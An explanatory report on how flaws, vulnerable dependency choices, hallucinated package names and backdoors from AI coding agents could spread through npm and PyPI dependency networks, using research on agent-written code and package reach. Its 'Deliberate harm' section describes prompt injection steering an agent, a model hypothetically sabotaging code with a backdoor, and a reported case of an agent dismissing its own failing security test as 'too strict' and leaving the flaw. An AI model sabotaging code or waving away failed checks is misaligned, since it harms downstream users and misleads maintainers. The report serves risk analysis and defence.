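# How flaws and backdoors from AI coding agents could spread through software dependencies

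## Packages, dependencies and the work of coding agents

Programmers rarely write a whole program themselves. They take much of it from packages, which are units of reusable software that other software can install by name. A package might format dates, draw charts or round sums of money. Packages are often open source, which means anyone may read the code, use it and propose changes. Packages also use other packages, so a mistake in one package, or harmful code that somebody adds to it on purpose, can end up in programs whose makers have never heard of that package.

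Since 2025 a growing share of this code has come from coding agents, which are AI systems that read, edit, run and submit code with little step-by-step human direction. They write and update packages and choose which ones a program will use. How far an agent's error can spread depends largely on package distribution systems that existed before the agents.

A registry is a public service from which people install packages, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Each version of a package that an author publishes there is called a release. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) reports that npm, the largest registry, had more than 3 million packages and 25 million releases in September 2024.

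If package A needs package B, then B is A's dependency and A is B's dependent. B probably needs packages of its own, which are transitive dependencies of A. A's author did not list them, but A does not work without them. On npm, transitive dependencies commonly outnumber direct ones by orders of magnitude. About a quarter of the GitHub projects that He and colleagues examined had 498 or more dependencies, counting both kinds. A developer picks only a few of these packages, and strangers pick the rest. A registry's dependency network consists of all its packages, with a link wherever one depends on another.

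### One new release, five packages

Take five invented packages. Shop is the program at the top, the one that customers use.

```
Shop
├── Invoice
│   └── Currency
│       └── Rounding
└── Calendar
```

Shop's developers chose Invoice and Calendar. Invoice's author chose Currency, and Currency's author chose Rounding, whose latest release is 1.2.0. Rounding's author then publishes 1.2.1. Which release does a customer of Shop get?

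The answer depends on which versions Currency's configuration file allows. By npm's convention, an author raises the last of a version's three numbers for a bug fix, the middle one for a new feature and the first one for a change that may break dependents. Currency's author can therefore specify a version range, such as 1.2.0 or later but below 2.0.0, and receive fixes and features automatically. Developers call this floating, and npm writes such a range by default when someone adds a dependency. The alternative, pinning, requires one exact version. Shop's developers can also use a lock file, which records the exact version of every direct and transitive dependency that a project installs.

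| Who has done what | Rounding release in a fresh install of Shop | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses version ranges | 1.2.1 | Any newer release below 2.0.0 |
| Shop pins Invoice and Calendar; the others use ranges | 1.2.1 | Any newer release below 2.0.0 |
| Currency pins Rounding at 1.2.0 | 1.2.0 | A new release of Currency that asks for a newer Rounding |
| Shop installs from a lock file made the day before | 1.2.0 | Someone at Shop regenerates the lock file |

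In the second row, Shop gets the new code even though its developers pinned every dependency they chose, because the version rule for Rounding is in Currency's file. A lock file covers the whole tree, but only for the project at the top. If Currency's author keeps one, it has no effect on Shop, because npm gives a package no way to pass its lock file on to dependents. A lock file also holds only until somebody makes a new one, and making a new one applies every range in the tree again.

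All of this applies only to fresh installations. A copy of Shop already running on a server keeps its old version of Rounding until someone builds or installs Shop again.

### From an agent's edit to someone else's computer

Suppose the maintainers of Rounding, the people responsible for it, ask a coding agent to fix a bug. The code is kept in a repository, a project folder with a full history of its changes, often hosted on GitHub. The agent reads the code, edits it, runs the tests and saves its edits as one or more recorded changes, called commits. Then it usually opens a pull request, which is a proposal to add those commits to the project's main copy.

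*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes a real case in which GitHub's agent, Copilot, received a description of a problem, wrote a patch and opened a pull request with a detailed explanation. After a human reviewer commented, Copilot addressed the comments in a follow-up commit and replied to the reviewer.

Many changes skip pull requests. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, found that Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, leaves most of its traces in direct commits and very few in pull requests. A developer who commits directly may read the change carefully or not at all. When a change is reviewed, the reviewer may be another program. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites a finding that automated review has overtaken human review in repositories that adopt agents.

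Agents seem to slow down review at companies. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) followed 718 firms and found a bottleneck at review after they adopted agents, with longer reviews, more comments from reviewers and a larger share of changes needing revision. In the 391 Java repositories studied in *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026), however, pull requests made with an agent's help took a median of 0.6 hours to merge into the main copy of the code, against 9.7 hours for human ones. Those were mostly small projects, with a median of three people opening pull requests, so many of the quick merges were probably developers accepting work they had just requested from their own agents. Widely used packages come both from firms with review policies and from hobby projects, where review can be very different.

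Maintainers also turn down many of the changes that agents propose. In a sample of pull requests that aimed to make software faster, drawn from a collection running to June 2026, maintainers merged 54.4 percent of the agents' proposals and 73.3 percent of the humans' (Peng, Calvo and colleagues, 2026, *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?*).

A change merged into Rounding must be built, published and installed before it affects Shop. The build turns source code into the files that users will install. It often installs the package's own dependencies too, so a bad release of one of them can affect the build even if every line that the reviewer read was fine. A maintainer or an automated job then publishes the files to the registry as Rounding 1.2.1. After that, the rules in the table determine whether the new code reaches Shop at its next installation, months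 later, or never.

Agents also install packages. An agent adding a feature to Shop may decide that Shop needs a sixth package and run the install command, accepting whatever that package and its dependencies contain that day.

### Flaws, known vulnerabilities and malicious releases

A flaw is an unintended weakness in code that someone could exploit. An agent repairing Rounding might forget to limit the size of the numbers it accepts, and release 1.2.1 would carry that weakness into Shop. Nothing happens at first, because someone must still notice the weakness, find a running program in which outside input reaches it, and work out how to exploit it. Many flaws are never exploited, and He and colleagues cite several studies in which vulnerabilities proved hard to exploit in practice.

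An agent can also introduce a vulnerability without writing flawed code. If it adds a dependency to Shop and picks an old release that already has a public warning, Shop acquires a known vulnerability. This too does no harm until someone attacks it, but an attack may well come sooner because attackers don't have to find the flaw themselves. However, a later release of the same package often already fixes it.

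A malicious release contains deliberately harmful code, so nobody has to discover a flaw before it can do damage. The harm begins when a computer runs the code, which can be minutes after publication. The release might come from someone who stole a maintainer's password, a maintainer with a grudge, or an agent acting on its own or under an outsider's influence. A backdoor, which is code put in deliberately to give hidden access or control, can instead stay unused until the attacker, who already knows where it is, chooses to use it.

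This changes which updating habits are good. If Rounding 1.2.0 has a flaw and 1.2.1 repairs it, Currency's version range brings the repair to every new installation of Shop at once, perhaps before anyone has exploited the flaw. But if 1.2.1 is malicious, the same range delivers it just as quickly. For this reason, He and colleagues consider malicious updates more worrying than ordinary vulnerabilities, even though they are rarer.

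### How much code agents write

Even a low error rate produces many flaws if agents write enough code, and by late 2026 they write a great deal. The broadest count is in GitHub's yearly report, *Octoverse* (2026), which reported that more than 40 percent of pull requests in September 2026 began with an agent's draft, up from 17 percent in March. That was 110 million pull requests in a month, roughly six times the March number, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). GitHub said that activity picked up around June and mentioned better models, better agent tools and more work running in the cloud as possible reasons, but did not say which mattered most. GitHub's totals generally include private repositories, so this is not a figure for open source alone. It also includes drafts that maintainers later rejected.

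The best-known figure from inside a company is Google's. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on April 22, 2026 that AI generated 75 percent of the company's new code, subject to engineers' approval, up from 50 percent the previous fall. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports this figure alongside a survey by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools. The survey's 1,149 respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted an average of 42 percent of the code they contributed in 2025. Neither figure separates agents from simpler assistants that finish a line as the programmer types, and no one has measured the share for the industry as a whole.

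Much of the research on coding agents in open source starts from AIDev, a dataset that Li and colleagues built. It holds 932,791 pull requests that five agents opened in 116,211 GitHub repositories up to August 1, 2025. OpenAI's Codex opened 814,522 of them. The dataset includes review comments and full code changes for a subset of 33,596 pull requests, which come from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks).

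AIDev was a large count when it appeared and is now a historical one. GitHub's figure for September 2026 alone is almost 120 times as large, although the two do not cover the same things. Researchers have since extended the dataset. *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (2026) uses a version whose curated table has 71,677 pull requests from six agents in 6,673 repositories, running to October 2025, and Peng and colleagues rebuilt the collection process to reach June 2026. (The versions are a little confusing: *Methodological Harness in Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) still gives July 30, 2025 as the end of coverage.)

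A bigger problem than age is that pull requests show only some of the agents. Khosravani and Mockus searched commits and configuration files in more than 180 million repositories for traces of agents. Over the months that AIDev covers, they found Claude Code in 7,102 repositories, compared with 1,915 in AIDev. They calculate that a census of pull requests misses 79 percent of the projects their method finds. Their method also misses many projects that pull requests reveal, and detected Codex in only 37 of the 84,704 repositories where AIDev records it.

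So every open-source figure is partial, and most are probably too low. Khosravani and Mockus found that, in projects with at least one commit they could attribute to an AI tool, such commits rose from 1.6 percent of non-bot commits in December 2025 to 6.7 percent in March 2026. aiworld.eu's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) examined a million repositories of critical open-source code and found an agent as co-author on 2 percent of pull requests in October 2025 and 10 percent in May 2026.

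These shares are well below GitHub's 40 percent. Part of the gap must be due to timing, since GitHub's number dates from after the summer surge. Project age may also explain part of it. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, compared projects created after August 2025 with older ones and estimated that 72 to 76 percent of the new projects used coding agents, against 26 to 33 percent of the older ones. The median share of AI-assisted commits was close to 30 percent in the new projects and 10 percent in the older ones. Packages with thousands of dependents are usually years old, so the lower numbers are likely the better guide to the code at the bottom of the dependency network, at least as of spring 2026.

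None of these figures counts releases. Many repositories hold finished applications or experiments that nothing else depends on, and registries do not ask authors whether an agent wrote the code. The closest evidence is indirect. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, date the arrival of coding agents to February 2025 and found that public software creation rose sharply around then, using measures that include repositories and packages. The timing does not prove that agents caused the rise, and a new package presumably has few dependents to harm.

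## What coding agents add to packages: flaws, risky dependencies and possible sabotage

Besides writing code, agents edit packages' dependency lists, and those edits affect what other people's computers download.

### Which versions agents pick

In *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026), Singla, Çakar and colleagues at Purdue University measured how such edits affect security. They used the part of AIDev that covers popular repositories and compared the agents' pull requests with a smaller set from humans. They searched each pull request for changes to the files that list a project's dependencies and found 117,062 additions, removals and version updates across seven package ecosystems. For every addition or update, they checked a public database for vulnerabilities in the chosen version that had been disclosed before the pull request. The count therefore covers only flaws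 that anyone could have found at the time by looking up the version.

| | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 6,618 |
| Dependency changes | 53,277 | 63,785 |
| Additions and updates | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Additions and updates to a version with a known vulnerability | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Share of those with a patched version available | 86.58% | 83.31% |
| Changes that removed a known vulnerability | 826 | 1,975 |
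| Net effect (removed minus introduced) | −98 | +1,316 |

Agents picked a version with a known vulnerability about once in 41 choices, and humans about once in 61. Both groups usually did so when a patched version was already available. But the agents' choices were further out of date. Fixing them required a major version upgrade, which may break code that depends on the package, in 36.8 percent of cases, compared with 12.9 percent for humans. A plausible reason is that models take version numbers from their training data, which is always somewhat old, though Singla and colleagues did not test this.

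The extra vulnerabilities in the versions that agents chose were rated below critical. A single version can have several vulnerabilities, and the agents' versions had 629 rated high, compared with 284 in the versions that humans chose. They had slightly fewer rated critical, at 290 compared with 305.

The net effect makes agents look much worse than the error rates do, but it should be read with more caution. Most of the gap comes from repairs. Humans introduced 265 fewer vulnerabilities than agents and removed 1,149 more, but whether someone removes old vulnerabilities depends a lot on whether that was the job. Singla and colleagues did not match the two groups' tasks, and they say the human numbers are only a baseline for context. In the table, human pull requests averaged almost ten dependency changes each and the agents' fewer than two, which suggests that the work was different. Some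 of the humans may have been doing bulk updates while the agents fixed bugs. The data also include proposals that maintainers rejected, so not all 924 bad choices ended up in a project.

### How often agents add a dependency at all

Another study of nearly the same data seems to conflict with the Purdue results. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) examined 26,760 agent pull requests in four languages and found that only 345 of them, or 1.3 percent, added a dependency. In the Purdue data, 45 percent of the agents' changes, or about 24,000, were additions.

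The two studies count different things. Twist and Zhang's percentage is a share of pull requests, and a pull request that sets up a new project can add dozens of dependencies. Their 345 pull requests added 2,128 dependencies. Twist and Zhang also covered fewer languages and skipped lock files. Still, 24,000 is about eleven times 2,128, and neither paper fully explains the difference.

The results for JavaScript and TypeScript suggest that the 1.3 percent figure may be too low. Twist and Zhang found added dependencies in only 9 of 7,480 pull requests in those languages, although 38.1 percent of the pull requests imported outside packages. Those nine added 95 dependencies, an average of more than ten each. That is roughly what one would expect if the search caught the files of new projects but missed single lines added to existing ones.

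Twist and Zhang also report that agents specified a version for 75 percent of the dependencies they added, and call this good practice. This is better than naming no version, but their method counts a range such as "below 2.0", so the figure does not show how many of these dependencies could install more than one version. Even an exact version does not help if that release has a known vulnerability.

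The added packages were mostly testing and development tools. These usually run on developers' machines and build servers and aren't part of the finished product, so an ordinary flaw in one is unlikely to affect a customer. But a malicious release can do damage on the build server.

### Flaws in the code itself

Published flaw rates for AI-written code run from a few percent to more than half. The tests differ so much that averaging the rates makes little sense.

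One of the hardest tests is *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, by Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026). They took 150 real vulnerabilities and removed the code where each one had been. For each vulnerability they made three tasks, removing a function, whole files, or a large part of the project, which gave 450 tasks in total. They then asked six coding agents to write the missing code again from a description that said what it should do but never mentioned security. Hidden tests checked whether the new code worked and whether an attack on the original weakness still succeeded.

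The agents produced working code on 73.6 to 91.3 percent of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 did best, producing code that was both working and secure on 25.1 percent, compared with 16.4 to 24.7 percent for the others. These results don't measure how often ordinary agent-written code is flawed, because every task comes from a spot where the original code was vulnerable, so the original programmers would have scored zero. Wu and colleagues also deliberately favored difficult cases among the public vulnerabilities. The test does show that code can pass every functional check and still contain the vulnerability, so a maintainer who merges once the tests pass would not notice it.

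Agents did best on memory errors, where the protection is a check right beside the code they are writing, but they still succeeded on only 34.3 percent of attempts. They did worst when security depended on an unstated rule, such as which data an answer may reveal. The six agents together succeeded on 0.7 percent of those attempts. Such rules are probably common in packages, because a package's author often doesn't know who will call it or with what input.

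Wu and colleagues then reran four of the agents with one extra sentence asking for secure code. The score for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 24.7 to 46.2 percent, two others improved by more than 15 points, and DeepSeek's model gained 1.1 points. Adding a reminder takes little effort, so maintainers may as well include one, but most of the tasks stayed insecure.

*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) reports that agents write less secure code when the existing code around it is insecure.

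Easier tasks give much lower rates of working but insecure code. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models from seven families, none of them Anthropic's, on 119 tasks that each asked for a short single function, with 100 answers to each task. Among the newest flagship models, 13 to 28 percent of the answers worked but were insecure. GPT-5.6 Sol was at 13 percent, but in Wu and colleagues' test it wrote such code on 64 percent of the tasks. Although it had tools only in that test, most of the difference surely comes from the tasks.

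Santos de Moura and colleagues also compared three generations of each model family. In every family, the newest flagship wrote more code that both worked and was secure than the first one did. But the latest flagships from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek had become worse at avoiding code that a crafted input can force to run for a long time. Smaller, cheaper models were usually no better than their flagships and sometimes clearly worse.

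One of their results suggests that careful package design can prevent the same mistake in all of a package's dependents, whether people or coding agents write them. When the task was to verify a digital signature, 73 percent of the working Go programs were insecure, against 4 percent of the Python ones. The difference came from the Python package, not from the models knowing more about signatures in Python. The package requires the programmer to name the signing method, so nearly every program named one.

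Veracode (2026), a company that sells security testing, has tested newer models. In its October round, the average model passed 62 percent of the security tests, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for the highest score, at 73 percent. In the previous round, reported in Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), the average was 56 percent and the highest score was 68 percent.

That progress is uneven. *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (Vonk, 2026) breaks the scores down by the four kinds of flaw in the test. Scores for weak cryptography and for SQL injection, where outside input alters a database command, were already above 80 percent and barely moved. The score for cross-site scripting, where outside input runs as code in someone's browser, rose from 15 to 18 percent. Most of the gain must therefore be in the fourth kind, log injection, which lets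 an attacker forge entries in a program's records. Vonk also notes that Veracode's blog post and press release do not give the number of tasks per category, so it is hard to judge how meaningful a change of a few points is.

### Agents and humans in the same projects

None of these tests had human programmers do the same tasks. The closest thing to a comparison is *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026), which searched the lines that pull requests added to real projects for patterns that often indicate a security problem, such as a password written into the code. It found at least one pattern in 2.9 percent of the agents' pull requests and 4.6 percent of the humans'. The human pull requests were from the same months as the agents' and came from repositories where agents were also active.

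This result is encouraging for agents, but the search had limits. It covered only Python, JavaScript and TypeScript in pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025, and the patterns it found are not confirmed flaws. The bigger limitation is that this kind of search can find dangerous lines but not missing checks. In Wu and colleagues' test, agents did worst at including checks that were unstated.

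Rates also varied widely between products. Claude Code's was 9.5 percent, about twice the human rate, but its pull requests were much larger than the rest, and the analysis included only 241 of them. Kraishan then tracked merged changes for 90 days. Later commits undid 6.1 percent of changes by OpenAI's Codex, 11.5 percent of those by humans and 14.5 percent of those by Cognition's agent, Devin.

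Kraishan and the Purdue team studied largely the same agent pull requests but got contrasting results. In 2025, agents seem to have written fewer obviously dangerous lines than humans but chosen known-vulnerable dependency versions more often. These results are compatible because models have plenty of the general programming knowledge needed to avoid dangerous lines, but an agent must look up current information about a particular release to choose a safe version. The version problem should be easier to fix, since a database lookup is enough.

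### Vulnerabilities that somebody traced back to an AI tool

Tests and pattern searches don't measure how many real vulnerabilities agents have caused. Georgia Tech's security lab SSLab tries to count them in a public tracker, *Vibe Security Radar*. Between May 1, 2025 and March 24, 2026, the lab found 78 published vulnerabilities that came from AI-generated code, 43 of them rated high or critical.

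According to its methods page, the Vibe Security Radar tracker starts with a public advisory, finds the commit that fixed the vulnerability and uses the project's history to identify the earlier commits that added the faulty lines. It checks those commits for signs of an AI tool, such as a line naming the tool as co-author or a bot's email address. A language model then examines the fix to assess whether the suspected commit introduced the vulnerability or only touched the same file.

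The result is almost certainly an undercount. The lab went through 46,831 advisories, but only 24 percent of them, or roughly 11,000, had a fix that it could trace. The method also misses any tool that leaves no signature, which skews the mix of tools. A similar commit search by Khosravani and Mockus missed nearly all of Codex's work. Claude Code was behind eight of the ten most recent entries on the tracker's page and Devin behind the other two, but that may have as much to do with which tools sign their commits as with which ones make mistakes.

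The count may also be low because vulnerabilities can sit in code for years before anyone finds them, and agents had been writing a noticeable share of open-source code for only about a year when the count ended. The 78 cases are about 0.7 percent of the advisories that the lab could trace, but this doesn't mean that agents cause that share of all vulnerabilities, or that their code is safer than other code.

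The number of vulnerabilities the tracker linked to AI-generated code rose from 6 in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to InfoSecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. The magazine wrote of tools "flooding software with new vulnerabilities". That seems premature, since these were a small share of the more than 4,000 advisories the tracker scanned each month. The amount of agent-written code was also growing quickly, so the rise does not show that the code was getting worse.

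Five of the ten most recent entries concerned a single application. Flaws in an application affect the people who run it and usually go no further. But another entry was in a cryptographic library, which other software builds on, so at least one flaw attributed to an agent has already been in a position to travel. (An attacker would have needed physical access to the device, which limits the harm.)

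A count of agents' mistakes leaves out the vulnerabilities they repair, and the public record of repairs is longer. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) identifies 469 security advisories whose fixes show signs of AI involvement. In 448 of them, the evidence is a direct attribution, nearly always in the commit message. Most of the advisories (431) appeared in the first nine months of 2026. Comparing the 469 with the 78 doesn't show whether agents fix more flaws than they add, because the periods and methods differ and many of the repaired flaws presumably had human authors.

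In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found 1,293 security-related pull requests among the more than 33,000 by coding agents in the curated part of AIDev, about 4 percent. Most of them added tests, documentation, safer settings or better error handling. Maintainers took longer to review them than the agents' other pull requests and merged them less often.

### Package names that do not exist

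Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. The plausible name may be a slight misspelling of a real one or a sensible guess at what such a package would be called. If someone then registers that name, anyone who follows the recommendation installs that person's code.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) reports the most recent measurement of how often models invent package names. In April 2026 Churilov put about 40,000 Python and JavaScript questions to each of five models, which gave 199,840 answers, and in November checked the suspicious names against the live registries. Depending on the model, 3.6 to 5.0 percent of package mentions were invented, and 2.2 to 3.4 percent of answers contained at least one invented name. In 2024 the averages were 5.2 percent of mentions for commercial models and 21.7 percent for open ones. The open model in the new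 test, from DeepSeek, did about as well as the commercial ones.

These figures are lower than those in earlier versions of the paper. Churilov had compared names with an outdated list and counted some correct code as wrong, because a Python package's name can differ from the name a program uses to load it. Fixing both mistakes lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

Attackers seem to have made little use of the invented names so far. Within about six months, real packages appeared under 25 of the 2,282 names, or 1 percent. The purpose of most of those packages is unknown, and researchers also reserve such names to keep attackers from using them. At least one contained malware, which npm removed. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously been used for malware.

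Churilov's list of the 104 package names that all five models invent became public by mistake in April. By November, only one of the names had been registered, and its package was empty. Names that had stayed private were registered at about the same rate. With so few registrations, however, this comparison could have detected only a large effect of publishing the names.

If 3 percent of answers contain an invented package name, and someone registers 1 percent of those names within six months, then about 3 answers in 10,000 would point to a package that a stranger has since created, and fewer would point to a harmful one. This estimate is rough because it treats all invented names as equally common, but it suggests that they are a smaller everyday problem than outdated versions.

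It may not carry over to agents, either. Churilov tested models that answered questions and could not look anything up, whereas an agent usually runs the installation itself. If the name does not exist, the installation fails and the agent has to try something else, which wastes time but harms nobody. This should happen with most invented names. The dangerous ones are those a stranger has registered, because the installation succeeds and the agent gets no warning.

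A package that a stranger has just registered has no dependents, so the damage is limited as long as the agent only installs it locally. In the previous section's invented example, Shop depends indirectly on a package called Currency. If an agent working on Currency adds the stranger's package to Currency's dependencies, and the maintainers release the result, Shop's customers can receive the stranger's package too.

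### Deliberate harm

The problems described so far can arise without anyone intending harm. When a person or an AI does intend harm, a coding agent can be involved in three ways.

A person may use a coding agent to sabotage a package deliberately. The intent is then entirely human, but the agent can write the code faster than the person could and perhaps make the accompanying explanation more convincing. AI developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but much of the work behind a malicious release, such as learning how a project is organized, looks like ordinary programming. People sabotaged packages long before coding agents existed. Agents mainly reduce the work involved, and they can also reduce the work of reviewing code.

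An agent may also be misled by something it reads, even when its user is honest. Agents read bug reports, documentation, web pages and the code of other packages, much of it written by strangers. A model receives these texts in the same form as its user's request and can mistake a sentence in one of them for an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The harmful change then comes from an account that the project trusts, and the account's owner may not know that anything went wrong. The possible damage depends mostly on the agent's permissions. If an agent can publish releases, it can distribute a harmful change without waiting for someone to merge it, which an agent limited to opening pull requests cannot do.

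In the third case, the model itself sabotages the code by adding a backdoor or weakening a protection, though neither its user nor any outsider asked it to. This would require the model to have acquired aims in training that its developer did not intend.

Such sabotage would be hard to distinguish from poor work. Wu and colleagues' security experts read 120 failed attempts and found that Moonshot's Kimi-K3 sometimes discovered a security problem by running its own tests, reasoned that the test was "too strict" and left the problem in. Nothing suggests that the model was trying to make the code insecure. But someone who saw only the finished code and learned that the agent had found the problem might well suspect sabotage.

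Counts of flaws and vulnerabilities are not enough to determine whether a model has ever sabotaged a public package. Georgia Tech's tracker identifies which commit introduced a vulnerability and which tool signed that commit, but it doesn't determine why the vulnerability was introduced. A backdoor that resembled an ordinary mistake would be counted as one. Identifying sabotage requires other evidence, such as developers' tests of their own models and investigations of particular incidents.

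An investigator would want the record of the agent's session, including the user's requests, the texts the agent read, the commands it ran and any reasoning it wrote down. If the user misused the agent, the harmful aim should appear in the requests, at least when they are read together. If outside text misled the agent, that text should be in the record. If the record contains neither, the investigator has to explain the model's own behavior, and should first rule out a plain error. A repository normally keeps only the code and a short message about the change, so unless someone has saved the session, the evidence may be gone by the time anyone finds the backdoor.

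## How many packages lie downstream

A package's reach is the share of a registry's packages or downloads that lie downstream of it, whether they depend on it directly or through other packages. Reach is an upper limit on how far a flaw or backdoor from an AI coding agent could spread through that registry's dependencies, because it counts every dependent, and some will never install the bad release.

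Counting the packages downstream of a given package requires only a list of packages and their dependencies, which registries publish. The search finds every package that depends on the given one, then every package that depends on those, and continues until it finds no new ones. Each package counts once, even if several chains of dependencies lead to it. In the first section's invented example, Rounding has three packages downstream (Currency, Invoice and Shop), while Calendar has only Shop.

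### Reach in downloads

A plain count gives an abandoned experiment as much weight as a package that millions of people install. He and colleagues therefore weight each package by its downloads:

$$\text{reach of } a = \frac{\text{downloads of } a \text{ and of every package downstream of } a}{\text{downloads of all packages}}$$

A dependent counts only if the version rule for *a* would let a new release in automatically.

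They illustrate the formula with eight packages, A to H. B has 1,000,000 downloads. C to H all depend on B, directly or through one another, and have 19,400 downloads in total. A does not depend on B and has 90,000 downloads. A bad release of B therefore affects 1,019,400 of 1,109,400 downloads, a reach of 0.92.

B's own downloads make up nearly all of that. The written definition covers only dependents, but the calculation includes B, and without B the answer would be below 0.02. Including B makes sense because anyone who downloads B directly gets the bad release too. The six dependents can account for only about 19,400 of B's million downloads, so in a real registry most of the rest would come from programs the registry doesn't list.

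The share of downloads a bad release affects can also be much smaller than the share of users or programs it reaches. Suppose Shop is a private program and its customers are the registry's only users. Each fresh installation of Shop produces four downloads: Invoice, Calendar, Currency and Rounding. By the formula, a bad release of Rounding affects three downloads in four, and a bad release of Calendar affects one in four. But every customer gets the bad code in both cases.

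He and colleagues applied the formula to a snapshot of npm from September 2023, with 1,566,434 packages and 7,873,239 links between them. They took the 1,000 packages with the greatest reach and assumed that an attacker compromises one of them at random. On average, this would affect 1.93 percent of npm downloads, or roughly 230 million a day at the 2024 rate of about 12 billion.

This baseline describes fewer than one npm package in 1,500. Since He and colleagues ranked the packages by reach, none outside the top 1,000 can exceed 1.93 percent, and nearly all of those must be far below it. Some at the very top must be well above it. The baseline also assumes that every dependent uses floating version ranges. Most do, but some pin exact versions, so the figure is probably a little high for a single new release.

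### Ordinary packages and central ones

Most packages reach almost nothing. Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues (2019), in *Small World with High Risks*, counted dependents for the 676,539 packages that npm had in April 2018. Only about 24,500 of them, or 3.6 percent, reached ten or more other packages. The five with the greatest reach each had between 134,774 and 166,086 packages downstream, about 20 to 25 percent of the registry. (The average is less clear. Zimmermann and colleagues put it at about 230, but it should equal the average number of dependencies per package, which they put at about 80, because both count the same pairs.)

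These numbers are old, and npm has more than quadrupled in size since. More recent data from PyPI show a similar concentration. *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (Tsakpinis, Schwenger and Pretschner, 2026) examined 718,750 Python packages in February 2026. For each one, it counted the package and all those downstream of it, then multiplied that count by how much the package's upkeep could improve or worsen. About 80 percent of the total came from 730 packages, or 0.1 percent of the registry.

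The measure tracks neglect, so a package already in perfect shape scores zero for improvement. It is still relevant to flaws, because upkeep scores range only from 0 to 10, while the number of dependents can vary by a factor of many thousands. Most of the concentration must therefore come from the number of dependents.

Known vulnerabilities are concentrated too. Robinson, Ikram and colleagues (2026), in *Original Sin of npm*, drew a random sample of npm packages, dropped those that had disappeared or been marked as deprecated or malicious, and checked the dependencies of the remaining 1,077,946 against public vulnerability databases. They found that 21.6 percent had at least one known vulnerability somewhere in their dependencies. The roughly 2.15 million cases involved only 1,515 different vulnerabilities. Seven of these accounted for a quarter of the cases, and 23 for half.

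Each appearance of a vulnerability counts as one case, and a package can have many. The most common vulnerability has about 179,000 cases in only 24,882 packages, so it must often appear several times in the same dependency tree. Those packages had 812 dependencies on average, far more than anyone would check by hand.

The concentration makes the problem easier to reduce than to eliminate. Repairing the five most common vulnerabilities everywhere would help 41.6 percent of the affected packages, but only 8.5 percent would then be free of known vulnerabilities, because most have others. Repairing the top 200 would raise that share to 73.6 percent.

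Some of this pattern may arise because researchers have more reason to search for flaws in widely used packages. The counts also include vulnerable code that a program installs but never runs, so 21.6 percent overestimates the share of packages an attacker could harm.

The consequences of an agent's mistake depend mostly on which package it is in. If mistakes were spread evenly across npm, about 96 in 100 would be in packages that reach fewer than ten others, based on the 2018 distribution. On average, only one in about 1,600 flawed packages would be among He and colleagues' top 1,000, but a mistake in that one could affect more software than all the others combined.

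Agents' mistakes surely aren't spread evenly across packages. Central packages may get more careful review, and they tend to be older, and older projects have a smaller share of agent-written code. But widely used packages probably also change more often, and each change is another chance for an error. Nobody seems to have measured how agents' work is distributed between packages with many dependents and packages with few. That measurement would be more useful for this question than another count of how much code agents write.

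Popularity is a poor guide to which group a package is in. Tsakpinis and colleagues ranked PyPI packages by downloads and by PageRank, a score that rises when other important packages depend on a package. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.31. They counted 311 of their 730 high-impact packages as having a single maintainer, but the true number is likely lower because they included every project under a personal account, even if others help. In projects where one person does all the work, there may be nobody else reading the code that person's agent writes.

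Agents can also spread vulnerabilities downstream through the dependency versions they choose. *PyPitfall* (Mahon, Hou and Yao, 2025) compared the version rules of 378,573 PyPI packages with a list of 67 known vulnerabilities. In 4,655 packages, or 1.2 percent, the rules accepted only vulnerable versions of at least one dependency, so every successful installation included a vulnerable version. An agent that pins an outdated, vulnerable release adds its package to this group, along with any dependents that have to accept the same version.

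Another 141,044 packages, or 37 percent, accepted both vulnerable and safe versions. These are less worrying because a fresh installation usually picks the newest version allowed. The danger is mainly on computers that already have an old copy, which Python's installer leaves in place if the package accepts it. Both counts would rise with a longer list of vulnerabilities. Mahon and colleagues built their list by searching databases for the phrase "Python library" and checking the results by hand.

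### Java, Rust and other registries

Arafat (2025), in *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?*, compared ten registries from the other direction, counting the packages that a project needs instead of those that need it. Arafat divides a project's transitive dependencies by its direct ones and calls the result amplification. Shop has two of each, so its amplification is 1. These are the results for five of the ten registries, with 50 popular projects from each:

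| Registry | Direct dependencies (mean) | Transitive dependencies (mean) | Amplification (mean) | Amplification (median) | 95% confidence interval for the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central (Java) | 5.4 | 74.9 | 24.70 | 4.00 | 11.8–40.9 |
| Go Modules | 7.7 | 27.3 | 4.48 | 1.67 | 2.5–6.8 |
| npm (JavaScript) | 30.9 | 52.8 | 4.32 | 0.96 | 1.5–8.5 |
| PyPI (Python) | 4.2 | 6.1 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.1–2.0 |
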